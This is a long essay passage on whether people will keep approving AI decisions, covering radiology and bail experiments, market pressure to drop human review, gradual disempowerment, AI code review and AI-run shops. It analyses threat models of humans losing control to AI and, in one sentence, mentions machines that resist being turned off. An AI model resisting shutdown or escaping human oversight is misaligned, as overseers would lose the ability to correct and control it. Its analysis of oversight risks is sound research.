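Many of the experiments used casual online workers, who might be worse than professionals at judging a machine's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 radiologists on the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read X-rays with no other information, with an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Five experienced chest specialists provided the standard for a correct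 diagnosis.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. This level of accuracy does not make it superhuman. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to them, but did not improve their diagnoses on average. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their error by 4%.

The AI's advice helped in some cases and did harm in others, and these effects cancelled out. It helped when the AI rated a disease as very unlikely and did harm when the AI's estimate was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain but misled those who were already confident. Optimally combining the AI's estimate with a typical radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so they had useful information to combine.

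The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate and the cost of a radiologist's time. For cloudy areas in the lungs, a common finding, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate.

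This result is a problem for people who hope human approval will keep machines in check. In the most accurate arrangement, the machine decides some cases alone, a person decides others without its help, and people rarely review a machine's answer before it takes effect. People still do much of the work, but a rule based on the machine's output determines which cases they see.

There are two reasons for caution. The AI was a 2019 design, so the balance may have moved further towards machines since then. The experiment also used the specialists' opinion as the standard of truth, so it would have counted the AI as wrong for noticing something that most of them missed, and could not have shown that the AI had surpassed them.

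### Judges and bail

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score is a simple formula based on age and criminal record, and it leads to a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the score in 948 randomly chosen cases out of 1,891.

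Nobody can observe what someone given cash bail would have done without it, so the judge's error rate is unknown. But random selection made the two groups of cases alike, so the researchers could calculate how much seeing the score changed that rate, and they found no significant change. The judge went against the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it.

The researchers also estimated that if the county had always followed the score, it would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have demanded bail from more people who would have behaved well. By the override formula, the judge must have been right in more than half of the overrides on those two measures. Replacing the judge with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, also gave worse results.

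In this case a person did improve on a machine, but the evidence is narrow. It covers only one judge, as Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) notes. The recommendation also depended on how much risk the county would tolerate, so the score may have done badly because officials set it too strictly rather than because it predicted badly.

A second trial, in four Utah counties, had almost the opposite pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in which judges decided from written files, without a hearing. The judges were harsher than the score. They demanded cash bail against its recommendation in 53% of all cases when they had not seen the score, and in 46% when they had. Judges who saw the score went against it, in either direction, in about 52% of cases. Overriding the score that often can raise accuracy only if the score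 is wrong in more than a quarter of all cases.

The judge's decisions and the score each seem to have reflected some risk that the other missed. In cases where the judge had not seen the score, 9.8% of people were rearrested within two years when both the decision and the score supported release. The figure was 14.0% when only the judge's decision supported requiring bail, 17.4% when only the score did, and 23.1% when both did. But these raw figures cannot show which was right, because requiring bail itself affects whether a person is free to commit another crime.

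Imai and colleagues have a deeper objection to such scores: they predict what a person will do if released, but a judge needs to know how bail would change what that person does. Some people will commit another crime whether or not the judge demands bail, and bail makes some people more likely to do so. The judge also has to weigh preventing a crime against keeping a harmless person in jail. As with Seattle's budget, someone has to decide what counts as a right decision before anyone can fill in q and r in the override formula.

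*Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI in the courts, reports that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of crime almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges may have had information that the algorithm lacked, which could explain some of this. But a model trained only to imitate judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Since the model learned only from their decisions, its advantage presumably comes from treating similar cases more consistently.

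The review also describes work by Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a statistical model to decide only the kinds of cases where these mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to people. Machines may therefore be able to improve bail decisions more than the simple score in Dane County suggested.

### Trusting too much and too little

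People can go wrong with a machine by accepting its mistakes or by rejecting its correct answers. Psychologists call excessive trust *automation bias*. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) shows why this bias is hard to prove. Doctors in that experiment were much less accurate when the AI's prediction was wrong, but doctors who had no AI did about as badly on the same cases, so those X-rays were probably just hard for both people and machines to read.

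Hospital records have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after their hospital system introduced an AI that flags likely clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patients' death rates barely changed, which is evidence against a disaster, but the study is descriptive and cannot separate the two explanations.

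The same curve would appear in a society that was sensibly learning to rely on good machines and in one that was giving up its own judgment. An institution can tell which is happening only if it regularly checks who was right when people and machines disagreed. Even then, an average can mislead. Some of the radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, at least one of these groups was using the AI badly.

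In the chest X-ray experiment, the main problem was that radiologists trusted the AI too little, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. Suppose a radiologist thinks disease and health equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by nine. An ideal reader would then put the chance of disease at 90%. The researchers' best-fitting model multiplies the logarithm of that factor by 0.26, so the odds rise only by a factor of 9^0.26, or about 1.8, and the radiologist puts the chance at about 64%.

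The AI's help sometimes did harm, which undertrust alone could not explain, since it would only have wasted some of that help. The researchers traced the harm to another mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's assessment as independent evidence, though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. If a radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and the AI then reports a moderate risk because of that shadow, the report adds almost nothing, and a radiologist who treats it as new evidence counts the shadow twice.

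If a radiologist has seen something alarming and the AI reports only a moderate risk, the radiologist should perhaps worry less, but the model predicts that they will worry more. The model implied that radiologists would adjust their assessments in the wrong direction in about 23% of readings, and their actual diagnoses got worse in those readings. Telling people to trust machines more would therefore not be enough. They would also have to work out how much the machine's answer adds to what they already know, which is difficult when they cannot see how it reached that answer.

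This explains why people often can't tell which of the machine's judgments they should correct. A strong feeling that the machine is wrong is useful only if people have it more often when the machine is wrong. The radiologists needed to rely on their own judgment when the AI's estimate was uncertain, but those were the cases in which seeing the estimate made them less accurate.

### What only the person knows

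A person has a better chance of correcting the machine if they have *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the machine lacks. In the X-ray experiment, the private information was the clinical history. In Dane County, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge had information beyond the score and the facts behind it, and the law required the judge to consider factors such as the defendant's ties to the community. For example, a judge may learn that a defendant has just started a job and cares for his mother. These facts give the judge a reason to override the score, and the formula could not have included them.

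People who know things a machine doesn't can improve on its judgments, but they lose this advantage once the machine has the same information. The X-ray algorithm lacked clinical histories because they are difficult to collect for training, partly for legal reasons. A hospital that solved those problems could give the machine the histories too. In Utah, the machine already had almost all the information the judges had, because the judges worked only from files. The researchers obtained everything the judges had seen and used a language model to process the police officers' written accounts. If a machine can read the whole file, a judge can improve on its decisions only by having better judgment, not better information.

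Some private information, such as what a council member knows about a neighbourhood association, will be harder to hand over. But an institution could ask its staff to report even that to the machine and let the machine decide. The machine would then need people to supply private information, but this doesn't show that it needs their judgment.

### Would a machine run a company better?

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that superhuman intelligence will bring much smaller advantages in the work of a chief executive or a president than in tasks like reading X-rays. Reading an X-ray takes a few minutes, and hospitals have millions of X-rays to learn from, while leaders make fewer decisions and the results may take years to appear. Barak and Edelman were answering the fear that hostile AI systems would defeat humanity, but their argument also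 applies to a peaceful handover. If they are right, a firm or a state can keep a human leader without falling behind.

Barak and Edelman argue that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, until the best model does no better than a simple rule and extra intelligence brings no gain. Weather models are useful for next Tuesday, but for a day next July nobody can do much better than guessing the usual July temperature. Companies and countries are even harder to predict because so many people react to one another. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to excel at work that people can assess when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a computer program, but to have little advantage in long-term strategy.

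They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive who uses AI engineers and AI advisers, and the advisers can explain how each proposal would improve something measurable, such as market share. The other is run entirely by AI, and its strategy may be so complicated that its owners have to trust it blindly. A long chain of moves and countermoves can justify giving up a queen in chess, but surprises would disrupt such a long plan in business, so the fully automated firm would gain little from its extra cleverness.

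As evidence, they cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above. If raw intelligence mattered most for leadership, they reason, the top leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about machines. Firms also choose leaders for charm, experience and connections, which lowers the average score even if intelligence always helps. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range.

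The point about prediction is stronger, but it favours human leaders less than it seems to. If a simple rule predicts the distant future as well as any other method, a machine can follow it easily and consistently, while a person may depart from it out of vanity or boredom. The model that outperformed the judges it imitated had this kind of advantage. Noise limits how well anyone can decide, but human leaders may fall well short of that limit.

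The limit on prediction can also move. Weather forecasts have improved greatly with better technology, though they are still less accurate further ahead. A firm can also do well over the next ten years without foreseeing them. It could notice a change in demand on Monday, alter its prices on Tuesday and drop the plan on Friday if it fails. If the automated firm made thousands of such decisions slightly better than its competitor, the gains could add up to a large long-term advantage. Barak and Edelman could reply that their human-led firm would use AI for those decisions too, but its chief executive would then be left with only the decisions in which skill makes the least difference.

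Research on bail is a modest test of the argument, because it involves predicting human behaviour up to two years ahead. Some of it supports Barak and Edelman. Even in the Utah group that the judge did not want to release and whose scores also weighed against release, more than three-quarters had no new arrest within two years, which suggests how uncertain such predictions are. In Dane County, a language model did worse than the judge. The statistical models that did better than judges are evidence against Barak and Edelman. But researchers can measure small improvements in bail decisions because there are many similar cases, which is not true of decisions such as whether to buy a competitor or go to war.

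A direct test of forecasting would give AI systems and experienced human forecasters the same questions, with outcomes known after a week, a year and five years. If Barak and Edelman are right, any lead the AI systems have should be smaller on the longer-range questions. Strategy would be much harder to test. Researchers would need many pairs of similar firms, one of each pair with a human chief executive and the other without, and would have to wait years for results, by which time the AI systems in the trial would be obsolete. Company boards will probably not wait for such a trial and will instead look at which of their competitors are making money.

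## Markets: how competition removes human approval

A company board may hand decisions over to AI only because a competitor did so and now sells the same goods for less, even if the board doesn't believe that AI makes better decisions. If firms that drop human approval grow faster than firms that keep it, approval will become rarer even if most managers would prefer to keep it. Competition is therefore the main reason to expect that deference will spread and move towards autonomous operation, which is the argument's third premise.

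### How approval becomes the slowest step

A wholesaler that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants might first automate tasks such as writing invoices and forecasting demand. It might then automate management, so that an AI system sets prices, chooses suppliers and schedules deliveries, and a manager approves each decision. Finally, it might automate strategy, so that the AI plans new warehouses and the board votes on the plans.

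People now mostly approve the AI's decisions, and they do that no faster than before. Suppose the AI needs ten minutes to work out a price change and a manager takes an hour to approve it, so the decision takes 70 minutes. An AI ten times faster cuts this to 61 minutes, and one ten times faster again cuts it to just over 60. If the firm then drops the approval, the decision takes six seconds. So the faster the AI becomes, the more the firm gains by removing the person.

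The number of decisions has a similar effect. A manager who can check 80 decisions a day can't keep up with a system that proposes 800. The firm can hire nine more managers, let most of the decisions wait, or let the manager approve decisions without reading them.

Delay matters less in strategy. A warehouse takes months to build, so a week of board review does the firm little harm. Review harms the firm mainly if the board rejects good plans, which depends on how well its members can tell when the machine is wrong. Competition is therefore likely to remove people from fast, frequent decisions first and from strategy last, if at all.

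Customers may then reward the firms that have dropped human approval. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* gives the example of data-labeling companies. Suppose human oversight raises their costs by 10% without improving quality, and one company replaces its overseers with AI. The essay argues that even if most buyers boycott data labeled without human oversight, the few who buy it will have lower costs and will eventually price their competitors out of business.

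The pressure to drop human-run suppliers applies only where the buyers compete with one another. A family can keep paying extra for toys from a human-run company because it is not competing with families that buy cheaper ones. The disadvantage of paying more also shrinks along the supply chain. If labelled data makes up 5% of a firm's costs, paying 10% more for it raises total costs by only 0.5%.

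Business partners add to the pressure. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, who expect fully automated companies to prefer dealing with each other because they can complete deals faster. A supplier that waits for a manager's signature could lose an automated wholesaler's orders even if its prices are just as good.

### Why it matters that economies need people

The possible loss of human approval in firms is part of the wider thesis of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying to, because the systems can't run without their work. The researchers consider this second kind of influence more important, and easy to overlook because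 nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain from supplying it, and she can pay for it because someone needs her work too. If AI does the work instead, people will have no money to spend unless they get it from something other than wages. Strikes lose their force, and a harmful industry that people refuse to work for can run on AI.

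Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then moved to other jobs. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over that judgment too, and could then fill new jobs as they appear. Their argument assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly all mental work, which is a much stronger claim than saying it will be superhuman in some fields.

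Firms face several pressures to adopt AI besides direct competition. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing power, but a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, while AI carries few equivalent costs. People may also stop learning skills that they expect machines to replace. If students avoid accounting for this reason, a firm that wants a human accountant in ten years may not find one, and will then have to automate whether or not the machine is better.

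Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich through shares or government payments, but machines make a growing proportion of economic decisions. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising pay would not prove that workers were safe.

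Companies can spend profits from AI on lobbying and advertising that shift laws and public opinion towards more automation. A government could tax those profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government more than it depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think such effects could reinforce one another until the loss of human influence became practically irreversible, which could even lead to human extinction.

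It is uncertain how much people's influence depends on being needed for work. Children and pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries spend a great deal on them, partly because their families care about them and pensioners vote. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their example does not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

### A model of market share

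A simple model shows how quickly a small advantage could spread. Suppose a market contains autonomous firms, which have dropped human approval, and supervised firms, which have kept it. The autonomous firms' sales grow by a factor of 1 + a for every factor of 1 by which supervised firms' sales grow, so a is their growth advantage. If their starting share is s₀, their share s after t periods is given by

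s / (1 − s) = (1 + a)^t × s₀ / (1 − s₀)

If autonomous firms start with 1% of the market and have a 10% advantage per period, they reach half the market when 1.1^t = 99, which takes about 48 periods. Their share is 9% after 24 periods and 91% after 72. Reaching half the market would take about 12 years if each period is a quarter, or 48 years if each is a year.

| Growth advantage of autonomous firms | Periods to grow from 1% to half the market |
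|---|---|
| 10% | 48 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 2% | 232 |
| None | Never |

A tax on autonomous operation that cancelled the advantage would keep these firms at 1% of the market. A tax that made them grow 5% more slowly than supervised firms would reduce their share to less than 0.1% after 48 periods. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use to counter gradual disempowerment and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The model gives another reason to act early, since firms with 1% of a market have less money to fight a tax than firms with half of it.

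A liability rule, by contrast, makes firms pay for the damage they cause, so they have reason to keep human approval as long as it costs less than the damage it prevents. Suppose approval costs $10 per decision, and dropping it causes one extra accident in every thousand decisions, each doing $20,000 of damage. The extra damage averages $20 per decision, so the firm will keep human approval. If the AI improves until dropping approval causes one extra accident in ten thousand decisions, the average falls to $2 and the firm will drop it. An insurance premium that reflected the risk would have the same effect. Where human overrides make decisions worse, as they did in many experiments that compared people and AI, insurers might charge firms more for keeping people involved.

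So liability protects human approval only while approval prevents enough harm. A tax can protect it for longer, but gives up some of what AI could produce. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the greater this loss, the more firms gain by evading the restriction, and that countries without it may overtake those that impose it. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. Laws can also require human approval directly, though that has a drawback too.

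The model leaves out several things that could make the change faster or slower. Supervised firms could quickly drop human approval themselves instead of gradually losing market share. An autonomous firm could go bankrupt through an error that a manager would have caught. The model also treats the growth advantage as fixed, although workers, customers or voters could change it.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the same omission weakens the whole thesis. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that reinforces the danger, not feedback that would slow it down. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technology. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so resistance could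 begin long before autonomous firms had half the market.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic pressure will weaken both laws and cultural resistance. The outcome then depends on whether people organise before automation takes away their bargaining power. Dockworkers can stop a port today by refusing to load ships, but they won't be able to once machines do the loading. Resistance should therefore have the best chance of success in the early periods of the model, when autonomous firms still have only a few per cent of the market.

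### When mixed firms win

The model assumes that autonomous firms have an advantage. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, tried to work out when they would. In one example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which gives most weight to the weaker skill. Each person working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Together they average 5 in both skills, which gives a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 in both would beat either person working alone but lose to the pair.

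Firms also have to coordinate their workers. In the example, each worker has a coordination score c, and output per worker is highest when the firm has

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

workers. With a score of 0.75, which the coders and writers have, the best size is 6. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once the score passes 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker. If AI systems crossed that threshold, very large AI firms could suddenly outcompete human ones, even after years in which AI had changed little.

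Imas and colleagues stress that these are consequences of their assumptions, not forecasts. They also cite evidence that AI systems still coordinate badly. In tests, teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Their model may therefore explain why AI can beat people at many separate tasks without yet having much effect on employment or market structure. Poor coordination also gives firms a reason to keep human workers for now, but not a reason to leave them the final say. A mixed firm could employ hundreds of people and let an AI system decide what they do.

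### Owners who cannot judge the strategy

People could own all the AI systems and still lose control of the economy, according to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin put to him the objection that ownership would keep people in control even if few of them worked. Duvenaud compared the owners to kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads with little room to manoeuvre. He thought people would be like a useless head of state in a machine economy they did not understand. He admitted that he had no conclusive case that owners would also lose their income.

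A shareholder can vote on directors and major proposals, or sell her shares. Suppose the wholesaler's AI proposes to close the company's most profitable warehouse and buy a shipping company, for reasons no shareholder can follow. If she can't tell whether the plan is good, her vote doesn't reflect a judgment about it. She can accept the plan or sell her shares to someone who understands it no better than she does.

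Shareholders, including most people with a pension, already own companies whose strategies they couldn't describe. But rival managers, analysts and large investors can study a company's plans and persuade other shareholders to reject them. If an AI that is superhuman at strategy writes the plans, none of these people can judge them reliably, and asking another AI system for a second opinion would only mean deferring to AI again.

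They would still have some control over the company's aims. They could forbid it to sell weapons, for example, and check whether it had obeyed. They could also insist on a strategy that a human board understood, but this might be expensive. If the AI's plans returned 12% a year and the board's returned 6%, an investment in the AI-run company would be worth three times as much after twenty years as the same investment in the board-run one. Few pension funds could justify that difference to their members.

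Investors may also move further from the decisions. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that the surest way to make money in an AI economy may be to pool capital and let a few people or AI agents decide how to use it. A saver would then own part of a fund run by an AI, and the fund would own part of a company run by another AI. She could still receive her share of the profits, but her opinion of the warehouse plan would have no effect on it.

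### Firms without human customers

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the extreme case in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. The batteries power the car in which a mother drives her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program, and each change raises profits. Eventually an automated investment fund owns the company, and the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could build mines and factories forever without making anything that a person wanted.

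His simplest version has only two companies. One buys steel to make mining robots, and the other buys those robots to make steel. They could keep trading until they had covered everything in steel and robots.

Alexander doubts that this would happen. The first companies have to sell to people, and the next ones sell to those companies, so every chain of sales should lead back to a human customer, and the money should lead back to human investors. He therefore thinks a closed loop would arise only by accident, and gives the example of two bidding algorithms that drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. But that loop only changed a number on a website, while a loop of factories would need someone to sell it land and energy.

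He also considers drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine could end up serving almost nobody. But this depends heavily on the size of the errors. If each company wasted 1% of what passed through it, about 37% would still reach the customer, but if each wasted 5%, less than 1% would. Waste on that scale would make the final product extremely expensive, so a shorter or more careful chain of suppliers should win the business.

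A reader objected in the comments that nobody can replace the consumer, because there are billions of people and even a largely automated economy would leave millions of very rich owners with desires. This seems right as long as the owners spend their money. If they reinvest nearly all of it, human consumption can shrink as a share of the economy even without a closed loop. Suppose consumption starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After fifty years, people consume more than four times as much as before, but their consumption makes up less than 3% of the economy. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment, and it could happen even if every company still had human owners.

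### Trading programs and AI shopkeepers

Trading firms already let programs buy and sell without human approval, because a price difference can disappear long before a person could approve an order. Alexander mentions plans for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, to exploit the time light takes to travel between the two markets. However, trading is unusual because a program's profits and losses show up quickly, and the firm can limit how much money the program may risk.

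Running a whole business has been harder for AI. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by its AI model Claude under the name Claudius. At first the shop lost money, and staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, Claudius had newer models and better tools, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them.

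Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses. A firm that replaces human approvers with a similar AI may therefore avoid the delay of human approval but lose most of the protection it provides.

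Claudius still could not buy anything without asking a person, and a member of staff stopped it when it was about to agree to an onion deal that a 1958 American law forbids. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a version in their newsroom persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

In April 2026, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, tried the idea with an ordinary shop in San Francisco that had a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one of its mistakes.

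The shop also has human attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves, but an AI system makes the business decisions. Demand for human service may therefore protect jobs in shops, restaurants and hotels without protecting human control of the companies that own them. Neither of these experiments compared the AI with a human shopkeeper, so they don't show whether removing human approval increases profits.

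### Programmers who can't keep up

Software companies provide better evidence about approval as a bottleneck. Programmers who want to change a company's code usually submit a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year.

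By April 2026, active developers each submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 before the order. The company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because there were more active developers. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

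The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half. In many of these cases, a person may have had formal control over the code but little real control. Towards the end of the study, the company was also approving some pull requests automatically.

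This is the mechanism inside one firm, although the direct pressure came from a manager's target and not from a competitor. Elsewhere the pressure has been harsher. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

The weaker reviews did no obvious damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, and bug fixes did not become especially common after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary. But these measures would miss serious failures and code that will be hard to maintain in five years, so they can rule out only a sudden fall in quality. A company that sees no harm for a year will probably not return to slower reviews because of problems that might appear years later.

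Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that reviewers are struggling. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. Another study it cites found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. He and colleagues found no such increase, but AI-written changes at their company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

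Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review, but the results give no sign that AI solves this problem. In the survey, 39–46% of developers used AI to write review comments with a person involved, and only 13–23% let it write them autonomously, even though AI is unusually capable at programming and errors in code are relatively easy to test for.

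### Slow adoption

The company that He and colleagues studied paid for unlimited use of AI tools and still took ten months to approach its target. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimate that AI raised a typical developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, not 2. The gain in older parts of the code was too small to distinguish from chance. Spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer in nine months. Firms without that money, or with older computer systems, will probably change more slowly.

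The computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s are a precedent. They raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. Imas and colleagues see no large effects of AI on employment so far, and report steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work.

These delays are evidence against a rapid handover, but only weak evidence about whether one will happen eventually. In the market-share model, autonomous firms have less than a tenth of the market halfway through the time they take to reach 50 per cent, and their low share would look much the same if they had no advantage. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow similar firms in the same market, some with human approval and some without, and compare their growth. The developer study followed only one company, so it can't show whether weaker reviews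 helped it take customers from its competitors.

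## Government and law: how official decisions pass to machines

Governments feel less of the competitive pressure that leads firms to drop human approval, because a tax office can't lose its taxpayers to a faster rival. They have other reasons to delegate, such as backlogs, tight budgets and rivalry with other states. Whether deference spreads in government, as the third premise of the argument claims, depends on who makes official decisions, and job titles don't reliably show that. Albania has an AI "minister" with no legal powers, while an Australian program that did little more than divide annual income by 26 led to false debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

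### Why superiors lose control of what they delegate

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in the magazine *Persuasion*, explains delegation with the economists' distinction between a *principal*, who has authority to give orders, and an *agent*, who acts on the principal's behalf. Principals delegate partly because agents know things the principals don't. A police officer on the street, for example, sees what is happening before any commander does. But without the officer's knowledge, the commander can't be sure that the officer used it well. An organisation can't maximise both its agents' freedom and its control over them.

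Organisations keep some control over the people they delegate to by setting rules in advance, reviewing decisions afterwards, and choosing whom to appoint or dismiss. Fukuyama thinks the most effective method is to appoint someone whose judgment and loyalty they trust. People can also set rules for an AI system, and can reprogram it or shut it down after bad mistakes, but they have much less influence over how it reaches its decisions and so have less reason to trust its judgment. In 1995 Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, went bankrupt because it gave too much authority to one young trader, Nick Leeson. Other banks then tightened their controls. Fukuyama doubts that people could count on recovering from a similar mistake with an AI agent, because they would not fully understand its abilities beforehand.

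Some of his examples involve machines that resist being turned off, which would not happen if the machines were aligned. But even if a machine is perfectly loyal, a minister who can't tell a good decision from a bad one gains little from reviewing its decisions, and doesn't know when to change the rules or replace the machine.

Governments also delegate to agents that know less than their own staff, because those agents are cheaper. Fukuyama's account does not cover this motive, which explains some of the worst cases so far.

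### One benefit claim in four steps

Suppose Dana, a warehouse worker, loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. A ministry has drafted the rules, an agency decides her claim, a tribunal hears any appeal, and the agency enforces the result. A machine could take over part or all of each step, and some of the officials' authority would pass to it.

| Step | What a machine could do | Authority that could go with it |
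|---|---|---|
| Drafting the rule | Write the text and forecast its cost | Choosing who qualifies |
| Deciding the claim | Check records and calculate the payment | Settling disputed facts |
| Hearing the appeal | Summarise the file and write the judgment | Deciding what the rule means |
| Enforcing the result | Send demands and take money from wages | Deciding when to be lenient |

Parliament may require only that claimants "actively seek work". If a machine drafts the detailed regulations, it may decide that this means ten applications a week, and Dana, who also looks after her mother, will probably not qualify. The minister who signs the 300 pages of regulations may never notice that number. When the rules are enforced, an official might let Dana repay an old debt at €20 a month, but a program will take the legal maximum unless someone has told it to make exceptions.

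A simple test of how far such a transfer has gone is what would happen to Dana if no person did anything. If her claim would wait, the machine is giving advice or needs approval. If her payments would stop, it is operating autonomously, regardless of its label in the statute.

### Machines that help write the rules

The United Arab Emirates has announced some of the most ambitious plans for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to link laws to court rulings and public services, and to suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. That June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

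These plans give the machine an advisory role, and the Emirates' rulers still decide which laws to adopt. But the advice could be influential, because ministers who see only the amendments a system suggests will rarely consider others. The plans would shift influence away from officials and lawyers more than from voters, because the country has no elected parliament that can pass or block laws.

In the United States, the law slows the transfer of official decisions to machines. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to help repeal about half of some 200,000 federal regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new ones with Google's Gemini. AI can produce a list of repeals or a draft rule in minutes. But an agency usually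 has to publish its proposal, consider public comments and explain its choice, and a court can strike down a rule if the explanation is inadequate. AI could also write the comments and the replies, but someone would still have to defend the result to a judge.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how much authority a simple program can take over. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, the program often divided the yearly income by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

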